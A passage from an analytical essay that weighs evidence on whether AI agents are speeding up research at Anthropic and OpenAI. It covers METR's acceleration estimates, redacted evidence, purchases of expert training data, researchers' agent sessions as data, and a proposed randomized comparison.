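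The published part of the case relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the main calculations:

| Calculation | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
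| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR guesses that AI assistance causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, then without AI assistance it would be about 1.2 times the old rate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the reason. But it reports that AI can't yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life".

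The assessment is thus consistent with agents that speed up research mainly by carrying out other people's plans. It does not show how the agents learned to do this, because one that learned to write training code from customers' software projects could produce the same acceleration as one that learned from Anthropic's own projects.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong, offers a different explanation for the benchmark trend. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length, and agents were then too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's scores changed in a similar way in late 2025. The second change might therefore be the same gain from large-scale RL, arriving later at a different company.

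METR accepts that causes other than AI probably influenced the late-2025 acceleration. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a similar account from Anthropic of one large jump in capability. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research, but said the details were too sensitive to publish. If nostalgebraist is right about the rest of the trend, METR's benchmark estimate is much weaker evidence that agents have become good at research.

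Outsiders can't settle this question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. That is plausible, since a list of what made its training work would be valuable to them.

Companies also have an interest in how large their speed-up appears, because a large one can attract investors and staff but can also bring regulation. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that in the private version of the same report, the central estimate was just below two and a higher true figure was considered plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR has interests of its own,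 since it depends on companies for access. One member of its team also received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

### What companies pay for

AI companies' spending is the other kind of record. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. In October, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had paid more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to build financial models and write prompts for Project Mercury. Sceptics such as Patel infer from this kind of spending that companies have to buy each skill separately because skills transfer poorly.

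Another possible explanation is that companies can buy examples of exactly what they want so cheaply that they have little reason to wait for the skill to emerge from other training, even if it eventually would. A hundred people working one 40-hour week at $150 an hour would cost $600,000, about the same as 68 research attempts of 3,000 GPU-hours each, or 250 days of agent use by OpenAI's median researcher.

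AI companies also buy training data to meet their customers' needs. A bank wants an AI that uses the right conventions every time it builds a merger model, and will not pay for one that can probably work out how to build it. Former bankers can demonstrate those conventions. Much of the spending may therefore go towards reliability and professional habits in skills that the AI already partly has.

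Data purchases are weak evidence about transfer because companies would make most of them whether transfer is weak or strong. Suppose there is a 95% chance that a company would buy banking data if transfer were weak, and an 80% chance if it were strong. Someone who thought weak and strong transfer equally likely and then learned of the purchase should raise the chance of weak transfer from 50% to only about 54%.

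Other observations would separate the explanations better:

| Observation | If transfer is weak | If targeted data is simply cheaper | If customers want the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| The price of expert data doubles | The company keeps buying for every skill it needs | It buys less and relies more on other training | It keeps buying while customers pay enough |
| It buys no data for some field | Scores there barely rise | Scores there rise, more slowly than with data | Scores there may still rise |
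| It needs a research skill that no customer wants | It buys or makes data for that skill | It does so only if the data is cheap | It has no reason to buy |

The last row matters most for AI research. A company that wants a model to choose between pretraining experiments would use that skill itself, so outside demand can't explain a large purchase of data for it. If a company spent heavily on expensive research tasks after years of commercial training, that would be fairly good evidence that the commercial training had not been enough. Companies do hire outside firms to build environments for AI work, including Trajectory Labs' exercises in resisting prompt injection, but customers also want that skill.

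### Researchers' own sessions

Companies may not need to buy much research data, because their staff now produce it while working. By October, agents at OpenAI ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI. The sessions include failed commands, abandoned approaches and times when a researcher stepped in. Corrections are especially useful because they mark a mistake and often include the better choice.

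Agents still do very little high-level planning, so the sessions contain far more examples of debugging than of research taste. The company can add the missing examples only if researchers explain their decisions to the agents or write them down elsewhere.

OpenAI's September post describes how the company classified sessions but does not mention whether it also trains on them. The answer would change how to interpret all of the post's success rates. If OpenAI trained its agents on thousands of its researchers' sessions, the improvement from March to October could come from the specialised data that transfer is supposed to replace. If it did not, more of the improvement would have to come from pretraining, commercial training or better tools.

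A company could measure how much commercial training contributes to research by comparing two versions of a model, one trained without office tasks. Each time a researcher delegated a task, the company would randomly choose which version received it, without telling the researcher. Random assignment would keep researchers' choice of tasks from biasing the comparison, and giving both versions the same tools would keep software changes from biasing it. If about half of the tasks succeed, a difference of five percentage points in success rate would be twice its standard error after about 800 tasks per version.
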